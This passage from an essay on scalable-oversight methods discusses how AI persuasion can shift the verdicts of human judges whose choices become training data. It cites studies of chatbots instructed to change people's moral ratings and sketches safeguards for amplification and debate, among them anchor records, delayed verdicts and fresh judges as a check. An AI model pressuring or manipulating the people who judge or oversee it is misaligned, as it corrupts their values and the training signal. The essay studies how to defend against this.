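The case for stronger prevention rests on the speed and scale of AI influence and on irreversible decisions. Friends and newspapers usually influence a person in several directions, and she has years to reconsider, whereas copies of one AI can push everyone in the same direction at once. A judge's changed verdict can also become training data and affect people she has never met, long after she has changed her mind again.

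The evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a neutral one. For acts that the first chatbot was instructed to make seem less serious, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly, and participants found both chatbots about equally convincing.

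The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle by chance when people rate the same thing again. The neutral condition wouldn't have shown this effect clearly because its ratings started near the middle of the scale on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance as the explanation. In the much larger follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the persuasion had faded months later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) likewise reports only a temporary shift in people's value priorities, towards personal focus.

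Even a temporary change matters if someone signs a will or trains an AI in the meantime. Safeguards should therefore depend on a verdict's consequences. Someone exploring an idea with an AI needs few safeguards, but using a verdict to train a widely used system calls for many more. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that alignment requirements should grow with a system's influence.

### A combination for amplification

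The combinations suggested here for amplification and debate are a synthesis of the measures above. Nobody appears to have tested either of them.

In amplification, the helpers cooperate and may share a bias, so the judge needs a reference outside the process. Before training, the woman would answer anchor questions, explain her reasons and say which ways of changing her mind she would accept. Developers would then pause training regularly, perhaps after every fifth round, and compare the AI's verdicts with this record instead of with those from the previous round.

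Developers would allow changes to the record, which the AI could propose but never make. If a changed verdict depends on a fact, such as the county's payment to the hospice, independent people would check the documents and correct the record. If it depends on a value, developers would keep the verdict out of the training data until the woman had thought about it for a few days without the AI. They would then accept it only if it came about in a way she had agreed to in advance.

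This would allow the accounts and the thought about the debt of thanks. If her figure fell by £2,000 a round, it would already be £10,000 lower at the first review, so developers would have a good chance of noticing the weeks of pressure. When presenting the same information in different orders gave different answers, the AI would act only on what the answers had in common. The process would be slow, since a hundred contested values would take most of a year if she needed three days for each.

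### A combination for debate

In debate, an opponent can already point out a bias, so the main aims are to keep that opponent and limit the pressure from both sides. Developers would assign one debater to argue for the hospice and one for the charity. The debaters would make short statements about checkable facts, and the woman could question them. Other judges would settle factual disputes and could stop either debater from pressuring her.

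A judge would give her verdict the day after the debate, without the debaters present, and again a few weeks later. Developers would train only on verdicts that she still held. This would exclude many verdicts based on persuasion that fades, but also some based on good arguments that she had forgotten. In every round of training, people who had never judged a debate would judge a sample of the same debates. If their verdicts increasingly differed from those of the experienced judges, the developers would stop training and find out why.

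Under these rules, no AI could tell the woman in the evening that closeness is favouritism. The charity's debater could still describe the charity's patients to her, accurately and during the day, in every debate about the bequest. If that gradually reduced the hospice's share to £5,000, the rules might not prevent it, and she would have agreed to those rules in advance.
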